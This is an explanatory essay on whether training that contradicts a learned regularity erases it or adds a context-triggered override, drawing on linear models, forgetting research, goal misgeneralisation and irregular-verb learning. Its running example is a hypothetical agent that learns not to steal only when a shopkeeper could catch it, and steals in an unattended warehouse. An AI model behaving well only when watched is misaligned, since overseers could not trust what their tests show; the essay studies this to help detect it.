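# When every training example contradicts a generalisation: whether gradient descent adds an exception or changes the rule

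## What the question is and the terms it needs

A regularity is a pattern that a trained neural network follows, or would follow, on inputs it has not seen. Later training can contradict a regularity, and in the extreme case every training example does. The network's behaviour in training then changes to fit the new data. What happens to the regularity inside the network is a separate question, and the answer determines how the network behaves once the situation changes.

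An agent, a program that acts in a simulated world, is inclined to take whatever it wants. Its trainers put it in a simulated shop, where the shopkeeper sees every theft and the agent loses points each time. After enough rounds, it stops stealing. It may have learned never to steal, or only not to steal when someone could catch it. Or the inclination may be as strong as ever, but a second signal cancels it whenever the agent recognises the training shop. All three agents would behave the same way in that shop while the shopkeeper is at the counter. In an unattended warehouse, only the agent that learned never to steal would leave the goods alone. (This example adapts one from a published chat between Alexander, a blogger, and Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher.)

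### How a network learns

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, its weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) pictures the loss as a landscape: each point on the ground is one choice of weights, and its height is the loss. Gradient descent walks downhill. At each step it works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and then applies one rule to all of them:

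new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. The slope depends only on the training examples, so differences that would appear only on other inputs don't affect it. The slope also flattens as the fit improves. Once an old mechanism stops worsening the fit to the training examples, gradient descent does little to remove it.

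Agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which trainers reward some outputs and penalise others. An episode is one finite run of actions that ends in a final state; *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a collision in a simulated navigation task. The learning algorithm turns the rewards from many episodes into a loss, which gradient descent then reduces in the same way. Large language models are trained in several stages. Pre-training on a large, varied body of text gives them broad knowledge, and fine-tuning then trains the pre-trained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

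Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data. Overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the data, allow the most such settings. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, uses a simpler test, whether a network has more parameters than training examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that large language models are often not overparameterised. But when a model with billions of weights is fine-tuned on a few thousand new examples, it has far more weights than it needs to fit them.

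Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Wilson's illustration is a polynomial with many terms, fitted to a handful of data points that lie on a straight line. Infinitely many curves pass through the points, but if the fitting procedure adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term, it returns the straight line. The same polynomial would also fit pure noise. In neural networks the biases are harder to identify, and chance plays a part. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, note that two settings of the weights can both do well in training but behave differently on new inputs, and that the random starting weights may help to determine which one a training run reaches.

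Weight decay is an inductive bias that engineers set by hand. It shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual constant in language-model pre-training. It adds that weight decay was once used to improve generalisation, but in today's large pre-training runs it mainly keeps optimisation stable. Weight decay matters for a contradicted regularity because it can shrink weights that no longer affect the loss, though it does so slowly. At a learning rate of 0.001, an idle weight loses one part in 10,000 per step and keeps about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. In a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same constant, it loses 0.1%.

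### Four possible outcomes

The regularity may never form. An agent that starts from random weights and meets the shopkeeper in every episode has no habit of stealing at first, and it may never acquire one. It takes nothing in training, and it has no habit of stealing to act on in the warehouse. But it has not been trained on warehouses, so its behaviour there depends on whatever else it has learned.

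Replacement changes the mechanism itself, so the old regularity no longer exists anywhere in the network. If the new rule is "never steal", the agent behaves the same way in the shop and in the warehouse. Training could equally well add a narrower rule on top of the old inclination, such as "do not steal when someone could catch me".

An override leaves the machinery in place and adds learned connections that cancel its effect on the output for some inputs. The features to which those connections respond are the trigger. The trigger is always present in training, so the agent never steals there. Elsewhere, its behaviour depends on what the trigger is. If the trigger is a person who could catch the agent, the agent will steal whenever a shop is unattended. If it is an accident of the training set-up, such as the pattern of the floor tiles, the agent will steal even in front of a policeman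 if the floor is different. If the trigger is present almost everywhere, an override will be hard to tell from a replacement by observing the agent's behaviour. The old machinery and the connections that cancel it both need weights, which weight decay penalises, so a long enough training run favours a network without either.

A memorised exception is a stored answer for one particular input, with no effect on other inputs. An agent that had only memorised exceptions would hold back in the exact scenes it trained on and steal in a new one. Learners can store such answers. Wilson describes image classifiers that fit a training set perfectly even though some of its labels are wrong, and still do reasonably well on new pictures, with accuracy falling steadily as the share of wrong labels grows. Memorisation is a less natural result when every example is an exception, because gradient descent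 adds up the slopes from all the examples. A change that helps with every example therefore gets a much stronger push than a change that helps with one.

| Outcome | Training episodes | Same shop, goods rearranged | New shop with shopkeeper | Unattended warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | takes nothing | no habit of stealing | no habit of stealing | no habit of stealing |
| Replaced by "never steal" | takes nothing | takes nothing | takes nothing | takes nothing |
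| Overridden; trigger is a possible catcher | takes nothing | takes nothing | takes nothing | steals |
| Overridden; trigger is the look of the training shop | takes nothing | takes nothing | steals | steals |
| Exceptions memorised | takes nothing | steals | steals | steals |

### Why it matters that every example contradicts the regularity

English has a few irregular verbs, such as "go" (past tense "went"), among thousands that take "-ed", and each regular verb in the training data pushes a network to keep the rule. In always-violated training, every example or episode contradicts the regularity, so the network must get it from somewhere else. It may come from the architecture. A convolutional network, used for images, is built to treat a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. It may come from earlier training, as it usually does when a developer fine-tunes a language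 model. Or it may follow from other things the network has learned. For example, an agent that earns points for gathering apples in an orchard may extend the habit to apples in a shop.

A habit's origin affects its chances of survival. As long as the orchard episodes continue, erasing the habit of taking apples would lower the score, so gradient descent tends to favour keeping the machinery behind the habit and working around it. A habit left over from an earlier stage of training lacks that protection, unless the network uses the same machinery for something that still affects the score.

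The training data also leave the limits of the exception open. If every example contains the trigger, the restraint could depend on the trigger or on anything else the examples share. Contrast data, meaning training examples without the trigger on which the regularity still holds, would settle the matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference such data make. The researchers first taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on data in which every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 had a white patch in one corner and the label 7, while the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 had no patch and kept their correct labels. The network mostly did not learn that the patch means 7. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it labelled only 9.8% of them 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised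 the figure to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase was not simply due to having more data.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model, in which the new behaviour can attach to the task (the kind of input) or to the trigger. A penalty on large coefficients, close kin to weight decay, acts like extra examples that pull against the new behaviour: *a* of them contain only the task, and *c* of them only the trigger. The trigger is usually a faint feature and the task a strong one, which makes *c* much larger than *a*. With *n* examples that contain both, and *m* contrast examples of the same kind without the trigger, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger turns up outside the task is

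share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *m*))

The paper uses *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 examples containing the trigger, the share is 0.03 without contrast data and 0.76 with 100,000 contrast examples. Without contrast data, even a million examples containing the trigger still give 0.03. Real networks do not always need contrast data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small language model, learned to answer one named user in German from about 50,000 examples that all contained the name, and the regression model cannot account for this.

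For the shop, the model suggests that the agent will attach its restraint to whichever constant feature is strongest inside the network. The restraint should carry over to the warehouse if that feature is the goods on the shelf, but not if it is the shopkeeper. Contrast episodes, in which nobody is watching and theft is rewarded, would teach the agent to steal when alone. Episodes in which it sees no one but still loses the points for stealing would push it towards "never steal".

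### Evidence that could tell the outcomes apart

The most direct test is to change the situation and see how the model behaves. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Tests like this work only if the tester thinks to vary the feature that matters, and an agent with an override may pass because every test included the override's trigger. Behaviour also cannot distinguish an override from a replacement that wrote in the same narrow rule, because the two can produce the same behaviour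 on every input.

Retraining speed gives a second kind of evidence. If the old machinery survives, retraining should bring the old behaviour back much faster than a fresh network could learn it. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. In the experiments of *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. A recovery procedure applied at that point restored almost all of the lost accuracy, and applied at the end of the new training it still brought accuracy to 96%. The comparison with a fresh network is essential because any network can learn some behaviours quickly. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) includes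 such a control. After fine-tuning that seemed to delete a model's ability to write stories with a twist, the model relearned it from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended with a lower loss.

The remaining option is to examine the network's weights and its activations, which are the values its units take for a given input. In the story experiments, the activations kept nearly all the information needed to recognise the stories when the learning rate was low, and somewhat less when it was high. This is limited evidence that the old rule survives, because a network can carry information that no longer affects its output. A better test is to remove the suspected cancelling change and check whether the old behaviour returns.

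In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model fine-tuned on facts about invented people. The model's recall of older facts collapsed, then partly recovered as it learned the new ones, although no old fact reappeared in training. Subtracting the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix removed most of the collapse, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model had retained the old facts, but a shift that pushed every answer towards the new ones had hidden them. The new facts did not contradict the old ones, so the experiment does not show whether a regularity survives when every training example contradicts it.

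## A small linear model worked by hand

A model with a handful of weights is enough to show how far gradient descent weakens an old regularity and how far it only cancels it. Take the agent in the shop again. Let x stand for the appeal of an item, and let the output be how strongly the agent reaches for it. The scene also has k context features, c1 to ck, such as a shopkeeper, a counter and a pattern of floor tiles. Each equals 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The output is

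output = (w + v1·c1 + ... + vk·ck)·x

The weight w encodes the regularity, and each v sets how much one context feature strengthens or weakens it. Earlier training left w at 1 and every v at 0, so the model outputs x in any setting. The new training examples all come from the shop, and each has all k context features on and a target of 0. The calculation below is an illustration, not an experiment. It uses the squared loss (half the squared gap between output and target) and, at first, no weight decay.

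### Where the weights end up

The slope of the loss for any weight is the model's error times whatever that weight multiplies. The weight w multiplies x. Each v multiplies x times its context feature, which is again x, because the feature is always 1. All k + 1 weights therefore receive the same slope from every example and fall by the same amount at every step. Their sum starts at 1 and has to reach 0, so each falls by 1/(k + 1):

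w = k/(k + 1), and each v = −1/(k + 1)

Suppose there is one context feature, the learning rate is 0.1, and the squared appeal of the items averages 1. The first step takes w from 1 to 0.9 and v from 0 to −0.1. The error is now smaller, so the second step is too, and it takes w to 0.82 and v to −0.18. The weights settle at 0.5 and −0.5, where they cancel and learning stops. With nine context features, w ends at 0.9 and each v at −0.1.

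Training produces a mixture of the two outcomes, removing part of the regularity and adding an override that cancels the rest. When the agent leaves the shop and every context feature is off, its tendency to reach for things returns to 50% of its old strength in the first case and 90% in the second. When j of the k features are still on, the tendency has (k − j)/(k + 1) of its old strength. With nine features, that gives 0.6 when three are on, 0.3 when six are on and 0.1 when eight are on. A tester who removed only the shopkeeper would therefore see a tenth of the old behaviour and might mistake it for noise.

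The values of the features matter as well as their number. If A is the sum of the squared values, w ends at A/(1 + A). One feature with value 3 preserves as much of the regularity as nine with value 1. A single feature with value 0.5 leaves w at only 0.2, so most of the change is erosion rather than override.

### Changing one thing at a time

If w starts at 0, the model already outputs 0 in the shop. The error and every slope are therefore zero, so training changes nothing and the regularity never forms.

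Contrast data have the largest effect. Suppose half the examples come from outside the shop, with all context features off and a target of x. Those examples require w = 1, so the shop examples require the v weights to add up to −1. Gradient descent finds this exact override, but with one context feature and small steps, w first falls to about 0.73, then climbs back to 1 as v approaches −1. A small share of contrast data leads to the same solution, but slowly. At 2%, w drops to about 0.5, and its recovery is roughly 200 times slower than the initial fit.

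The trigger also depends on the kind of contrast. If the contrast examples remove only the shopkeeper and leave the other features on, the whole override attaches to the shopkeeper. If they remove all the features at once, the override spreads evenly over them. If the agent loses points outside the shop too, w falls to 0 and no override remains. The table gives the end points for nine context features.

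| Training, starting from w = 1 unless stated | Output outside the shop | Output in the shop without the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Shop examples only | 0.9x | 0.1x |
| Shop examples only, starting from w = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus contrast: all features off, target x | x | 0.11x |
| Plus contrast: only the shopkeeper off, target x | x | x |
| Plus examples with all features off, target 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop examples only, with weight decay, very long run | 0 | 0 |

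Weight decay, unlike the examples, shrinks all the weights by the same percentage. Once the model has fitted the shop data, w and the v weights cancel, and they still cancel as they shrink, so the training loss does nothing to stop this. The regularity and its override therefore fade together. At the pre-training settings described earlier, both halve about every 6,900 steps, so a short fine-tuning run would hardly change them. Contrast data prevent the fading, because the loss outside the shop rises as soon as w shrinks.

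Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, ran almost the same model with a different target. Two weights, starting at −1 and 1, were trained to add using the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Within about ten steps they reached roughly 0 and 2, which fits the example but does not add other numbers correctly. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved them to 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit, and the model could add. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that this two-stage pattern holds for a broad class of smooth losses when weight decay is very small. Training first fits the data as if there were no decay. Then, after a time inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, the weights drift towards smaller values while still fitting the data. This drift improves Musat's model, but in the shop example it removes the old regularity.

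### Why gradient descent stops there

The split between erosion and override follows from a general result. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that when gradient descent fits a linear model perfectly under the squared loss, it ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that the inputs span, and only one perfect fit can be reached that way. The step size and the choice of examples for each step don't change which fit that is.

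With one context feature, the weights fit the data perfectly whenever w + v = 0. Erasing the regularity (w = 0, v = 0) and building an exact override (w = 1, v = −1) both require moving a distance of 1 from the start. The nearest perfect fit is a compromise between them (w = 0.5, v = −0.5), 0.71 from the start. With nine context features, an exact override is 0.333 away and the nearest fit is 0.316 away, so the two almost coincide, while erasure still requires moving a distance of 1.

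In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) apply the same principle to tasks learned one after another. Each new task moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it, and forgetting is the error this causes on earlier tasks. In the shop model the old and new tasks are compatible, since an exact override satisfies both. Gradient descent on the shop data misses the override because those data don't require it. Alternating between the two tasks approaches it in stages. Training outside the shop restores w to 1 and leaves v at −0.5, and training inside again brings them to 0.75 and −0.75. After another round ending in the shop, w is 0.875, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

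Goldfarb and Hand (2025) proved in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* that, for a pair of regression tasks, a sufficiently overparameterised model still has low error on the first task after training on the second. Raising k has a similar effect here, because the decrease is spread over more weights and w loses less.

The nearest-fit rule also gives the relative sizes of shared changes and memorised exceptions. Suppose each of n equally appealing items has its own extra weight, which affects only that item, and there is still one context feature. With a single example, w, v and the item's own weight each fall by 1/3. With 1,000 examples, w and v each fall by 0.4998, and each item's own weight falls by 0.0005.

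*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) builds a general account of learning on this imbalance. It proposes that gradient descent finds general patterns because similar examples produce similar slopes. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a six-weight linear model and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and all four share the sixth. The sixth weight gets four times the slope of the weights on the examples' own features, so it ends at 0.8 and they end at 0.2. On a held-out example, the model comes within 0.2 of the right answer. Without the shared feature, the model fits the training examples equally well but outputs 0 on the held-out one.

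The experiments support the idea, though less cleanly. Chatterjee trained a network on handwritten digits after shuffling between 0 and 100% of the labels. The network fitted every version perfectly, but in the mixed versions it learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the mislabelled ones. On a large set of photographs, Chatterjee and Zielinski found that a step that helped one example also helped others, with the total peaking at about 40. The figures were much lower when they replaced the photographs with noise, but surprisingly high when they trained another network on noise. They also acknowledge that the mathematical bound they derive is extremely loose.

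When every training example violates the generalisation, coherent gradients favour shared changes over stored answers. But every example shares both w and the context weights, so coherence doesn't determine how much of the change will be erosion and how much override. That depends on how strong the context features are.

### Networks that learn their own features

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it can behave almost as if it were. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two regimes. In the lazy regime, each weight moves so little that the network's internal features stay fixed. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model on those features, so the nearest-fit rule carries over. In the rich regime, the features change. The regime depends largely on the scale of the starting weights and of the output. Fine-tuned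 language models are often close to the lazy regime, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights keeps them there.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) reports simulations of networks with several linear layers, in which lazy networks followed the single-layer theory as they moved from task to task but feature-learning networks did not. Even a little nonlinearity makes the rule approximate. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models with one or two ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. On random data with many more dimensions than examples, gradient descent lands close to the smallest-weight fit but not exactly on it, and for worst-case data no such rule holds.

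The weights of successive layers also multiply, and a second calculation shows what that changes. Replace w with the product of two equal weights, so that the regularity starts at strength S. Replace each v with the product of a first weight r, which measures how strongly the network already represents that context feature, and a second weight that starts at 0. After training on the shop examples in very small steps, the fraction of the regularity that survives is

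fraction = √(k·r² / (4S + k·r²))

With S = 1 and r = 1, the surviving fraction is 0.45 for one context feature and 0.83 for nine, close to the linear model's 0.5 and 0.9. If r is 0.1, the fractions drop to 0.05 and 0.15. If r is 0, each weight in a context path gets a slope proportional to the other, so both stay at zero, no override can form, and the regularity disappears entirely. In the linear model, the surviving fraction does not depend on S. Here, raising S from 1 to 4 with nine features and r = 1 cuts it from 0.83 to 0.6, because a product of two large weights changes faster than a product of two small ones.

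*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives a related effect for networks built from such products. In one of the four regimes it identifies, the penalty for using a feature in fine-tuning is inversely proportional to the feature's strength after pre-training. The regime depends on the scale of the weights before pre-training and how that scale differs between layers. In an image classifier, changing those scales altered how well the network later learned two new classes. But the analysis resets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, so it shows which features fine-tuning will use but not how training undoes an old output.

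Distance from the starting weights is also a poorer guide to which fit gradient descent will find once features change during training. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, compare the sum of two weights with their product, each fitted to one example. A very weak penalty on distance from the starting weights selects the same fit as plain gradient descent for the sum, but for the product the fits differ however weak the penalty is. They prove that the fits also differ for wide feature-learning networks, under one technical assumption. They also fine-tuned pre-trained networks to estimate ages from faces and scores from reviews. Strong weight decay badly damaged performance on new data, while weak decay combined with early stopping did little harm. The slow fading in the shop model may therefore be a mild version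 of what decay does to a pre-trained network.

### What the later cases can test

The model gives several predictions that could fail.

- After always-violated training without contrast data, a regularity that existed beforehand should return at reduced strength when the trigger is absent, and more of it should return when the trigger was prominent. A return at full strength would point to other training data that still rely on the regularity.
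- The return should be gradual. Scenes that share half their features with training should bring back roughly half the effect.
- Contrast data should make the override more exact, and contrast that varies a single feature should tie the override to that feature.
- Long training with weight decay should weaken the return, with no sign of it in the training loss.
- Where exceptions are rare and regular examples plentiful, as with English verbs, the regular examples should hold w in place and the network should store the exceptions separately. A solvable theory of rules and random facts takes up that balance in larger models.

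Some of these depend on the squared loss, which is at its minimum once the output reaches its target. Classifiers and language models use losses that keep falling as the model grows more confident in the correct answer. Suppose the shop model used the usual logistic function to give a probability of stealing an item with x = 1. All the weights would keep falling past the point of balance. With one context feature, w would reach 0 when the probability reached 27%, and further training would make it negative, so that the agent avoided appealing items everywhere. With nine features, w would stay positive until the probability reached about 0.01%. Gunasekar and colleagues also show that some other optimisation methods end at different fits, which can depend on the step size. Most large networks do not use plain gradient descent.

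The largest simplification is that the model is given its context features and represents the whole regularity with one number. Training can shrink the inclination to take things or subtract from it, but cannot construct a feature such as "someone could catch me" from a shopkeeper's position and the direction of a gaze. Nor can it turn the inclination into a different rule that gives the same answers in the shop.

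## Irregular verbs and other single exceptions to a rule

English speakers add "-ed" to new verbs such as "spam" to form the past tense, but about 180 verbs, including "go", are irregular. Learners have to produce "went" while still using "-ed" for regular verbs, and psychologists and linguists have argued since the 1980s about how a child or a neural network manages both.

The argument started with a mistake children make, called over-regularisation. Many children say "went" at first, later sometimes say "goed", and eventually return to "went". Adults don't say "goed", so children are unlikely to have copied it. They must have picked up a general pattern and applied it to a verb they had already heard used differently.

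### One network or a rule and a list

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a single network on both regular and irregular verbs. It had 460 input units for the sounds of the verb's root, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and a weight between every input and every output. No unit stood for a word or for the "-ed" rule. Whenever an output unit was wrong, the learning procedure changed the weights to it from the active inputs by a fixed amount, in the direction that reduced the error.

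Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds, the researchers added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained for another 190 rounds. Performance on the common irregular verbs immediately dropped, and for about 20 rounds the network favoured forms such as "gived" over the correct ones. It then recovered, and by the end of training it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

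A much smaller network, with eight input units and eight output units, shows how this happens. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pattern, until each output unit was right about 90% of the time. They then trained it on all 18 patterns, and after ten rounds it applied the rule to the exception. After 40 rounds it still got units 7 and 8 wrong more than half the time on that pattern. It began to accommodate the exception only once it made very few mistakes on the 17 regular patterns, and after 500 rounds it was nearly always right.

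The solution is a small override. Suppose input 7 has a weight of −3 to output 7, which keeps that output off, as the rule requires, and inputs 1 and 4 each have a weight of +2 to the same output. When 1, 4 and 7 are all on, the total is +1 and output 7 comes on, which is the exception. When only one of 1 and 4 is on with 7, the total is −1 and the rule holds. The combination of 1 and 4 triggers the exception, while the weight that encodes the rule is still there. That weight has to be stronger because of the exception. If only these three weights matter, keeping every total at least 1 away from zero requires a rule weight of −3 or lower, whereas −1 would be enough without the exception.

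Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, rejected the single network. They argued that people have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, and a separate memory for irregular forms. When memory supplies "went", it blocks the rule. They also attributed the network's dip in performance to its training schedule, because the dip came exactly when the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%. In transcripts of children's speech, regular verbs made up about half of the verbs at every stage, with no jump before the errors began.

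Their other argument was that a system of explicit rules can produce the same dip. In the system they sketched, each candidate pattern's score is its strength multiplied by how well it matches the verb. For example, an irregular pattern with a strength of 1 and a match of 0.75 scores 0.75. If "-ed" has a match of 0.2, it scores 0.4 at a strength of 2 and loses. At a strength of 4 it scores 0.8 and wins, and the system starts making an error it had avoided before. An over-regularised verb is therefore evidence of a general pattern, but it does not show whether the learner has one mechanism or two.

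The two accounts agree more than the dispute suggests about whether an exception changes the rule. Both keep the mechanism that produces "-ed" and add something that stops it from determining the past tense of "go". They disagree about whether the exception is stored separately. In the single network, the weights that produce "went" also help to produce the past tenses of other verbs.

### The order of learning

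In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the speech of 83 children. The median child over-regularised only 2.5% of them. Children used the correct forms for an extended period before their first error, and the error rate did not correlate with the number or proportion of regular verbs in the speech of parents or children. The more often a parent used an irregular form, the less often the child got it wrong. The researchers concluded that children say "goed" when they fail to retrieve "went" and fall back on the rule.

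Others contested this picture. *More Overregularizations After All* (2000) argues that a low overall rate can conceal periods with many errors, and it identifies substantial periods of this kind in three children recorded between the ages of about two and five. McClelland and Patterson (2002) pointed out that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, as a network would, whereas a rule should appear suddenly. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won. Newer networks then overcame many, but not all, of the original objections. The network that Kirov and Cotterell trained for *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) learned both regular and irregular verbs and generalised to new ones. Its performance on irregular verbs dipped slightly and repeatedly instead of falling sharply once.

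Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, tested whether a dip can occur when the training data stay the same. Sabatelli trained a small network on a sine curve, with 0.8 added to the target between 0.55 and 0.70 on the horizontal axis. About 15% of the examples came from that stretch. Early in training, the network's output there was about 0.65 above the sine curve, then fell to 0.43 and later approached the correct 0.8. The drop was about 0.5 when these exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, and almost zero when they made up 40%.

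A dip can therefore occur without any change in the training data. But in this experiment, the early success may not mean that the network had learned the exception, and the dip may just be the network learning the rule. The sine curve is well below zero in that stretch, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere is already about 0.70 above it on average. Sabatelli also tried three other curves and found a clear dip for two of them. The curve without a dip is well above zero in the same stretch, so a network that outputs 0 starts about 0.48 below it and has no accidental early success to lose.

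The later recovery is easier to explain. While the network still gets most regular examples wrong, their slopes dominate the sum. Once it fits them, their slopes shrink, and the exceptions account for most of the remaining error.

### Exceptions planted in an artificial language

In *Compositionality Decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) controlled the number of exceptions by inventing a language whose sentences are instructions for editing strings of letters. The instruction "echo" repeats the last letter, and "remove_first" discards the first of two strings, so "echo remove_first A , B C" gives B C C. They chose four pairs of instructions and changed what each pair meant when its members occurred together, so the correct answer to this example became A B C.

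Every training sentence with one of these four pairs contradicted the rule, although most of the roughly 85,000 training sentences supported it. A network could arrive at B C C only by combining what it had learned about each instruction from other sentences.

The team compared three designs: a Transformer, the design behind most current language models; a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text and combines them; and an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time. In the main test, there was one exception for every 1,000 occurrences of the rarer instruction in the pair. The table shows the highest percentage of exceptions to which each design applied the rule at any point in training, averaged over three runs.

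| Frequency of exceptions | Transformer | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | keeps applying the rule | learns some exceptions | keeps applying the rule |
| 0.1% | 88%, then learns the exceptions | 79%, then learns the exceptions | 68%, then often gives an answer that fits neither |
| 0.5% | hardly any over-generalisation | hardly any over-generalisation | hardly any over-generalisation |

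The LSTM never fully learned both the rule and the rare exceptions. It stopped giving the regular answer to many of the exceptions without learning the right one, and its final accuracy on them was well below its accuracy on the data as a whole. It did not have this problem at an exception rate of 0.5%, so the architecture can handle exceptions if the training data contains enough of them. Hupkes and colleagues warn against ranking the architectures from these results, because they did not vary settings such as the number of layers.

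The total amount of data was fixed, so the number of exceptions rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also does not show what the successful networks learned. Hupkes and colleagues call it memorisation, but they measured it on the training sentences. Tests on new sentences containing the same pairs could show whether a network had instead learned to override the rule whenever one of those pairs appears.

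### A scale from regular to exceptional

Most data do not divide neatly into rules and exceptions. "Sing" and "ring" are irregular, but they follow a pattern of their own. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, therefore gave each training example a consistency score:

score = the chance that a network predicts the example's label after training only on other examples, averaged over training sets of different sizes

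An example scores near 1 if even a small sample of the other data is enough to predict its label. It scores near 0 if its label remains unpredictable or if the other data suggest a different one. Estimating this separately for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, would require more than two trillion training runs. The researchers instead trained 2,000 networks at each of several sample sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and tested each network on the images left out of its sample.

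The lowest-scoring images included mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones. For some of them, networks trained on 90% of the data chose the given label less often than random guessing would. Jiang and colleagues compare this to saying "goed" instead of "went", because a network gets the exception wrong more reliably as it learns the general pattern better.

During ordinary training, networks also learned higher-scoring examples earlier, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for the best measure of learning speed. With plain gradient descent on small batches and a large initial learning rate, the network barely learned the lowest-scoring images early on. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, it learned groups of images with different scores at a more similar pace, but reached a lower accuracy on new images, 93% against 95%. Jiang and colleagues, like Chatterjee, attribute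 the order of learning to the similar slopes that consistent examples produce.

However, an image can score low either because it is mislabelled, and so contradicts the images it resembles, or because it is rare and few images resemble it. When Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring examples from a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy at first improved, because many were mislabelled. It fell after they had removed about 10,000, because they were also removing rare examples with correct labels. Only the mislabelled images are like irregular verbs, which contradict a pattern that the other data support.

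Children can say "went" before they say "goed", which seems to conflict with the finding that exceptions are learned last. Frequency may explain the difference. The network was trained on each image equally often, while many of the most common English verbs are irregular. A child may hear "went" often enough to learn it before learning the general pattern.

### Recent tests with verbs and language models

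The Tolerance Principle, a proposal from linguistics, predicts that a learner will adopt a rule covering N words only if no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions, or about 22 when N is 100. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) tested this on BabyBERTa, a language model designed to learn from roughly as much language as a child might hear. The predicted threshold made no significant difference. Accuracy rose with the total number of exposures. At some training set sizes, such as 4,000 sentences, the model learned nothing in four passes through the data but a substantial amount in ten. This is more like the gradual competition in Rumelhart and McClelland's network than a decision to accept or reject a rule.

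The number of exceptions is a poor guide to how much they disturb a rule, because the kind of exception also matters. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) examined networks that form the Japanese past tense. One group of irregular verbs made up less than 1% of the data but caused 30 to 43% of the remaining errors, mostly in words with doubled consonants. Removing that group improved performance on new verbs more than removing all the irregular verbs did.

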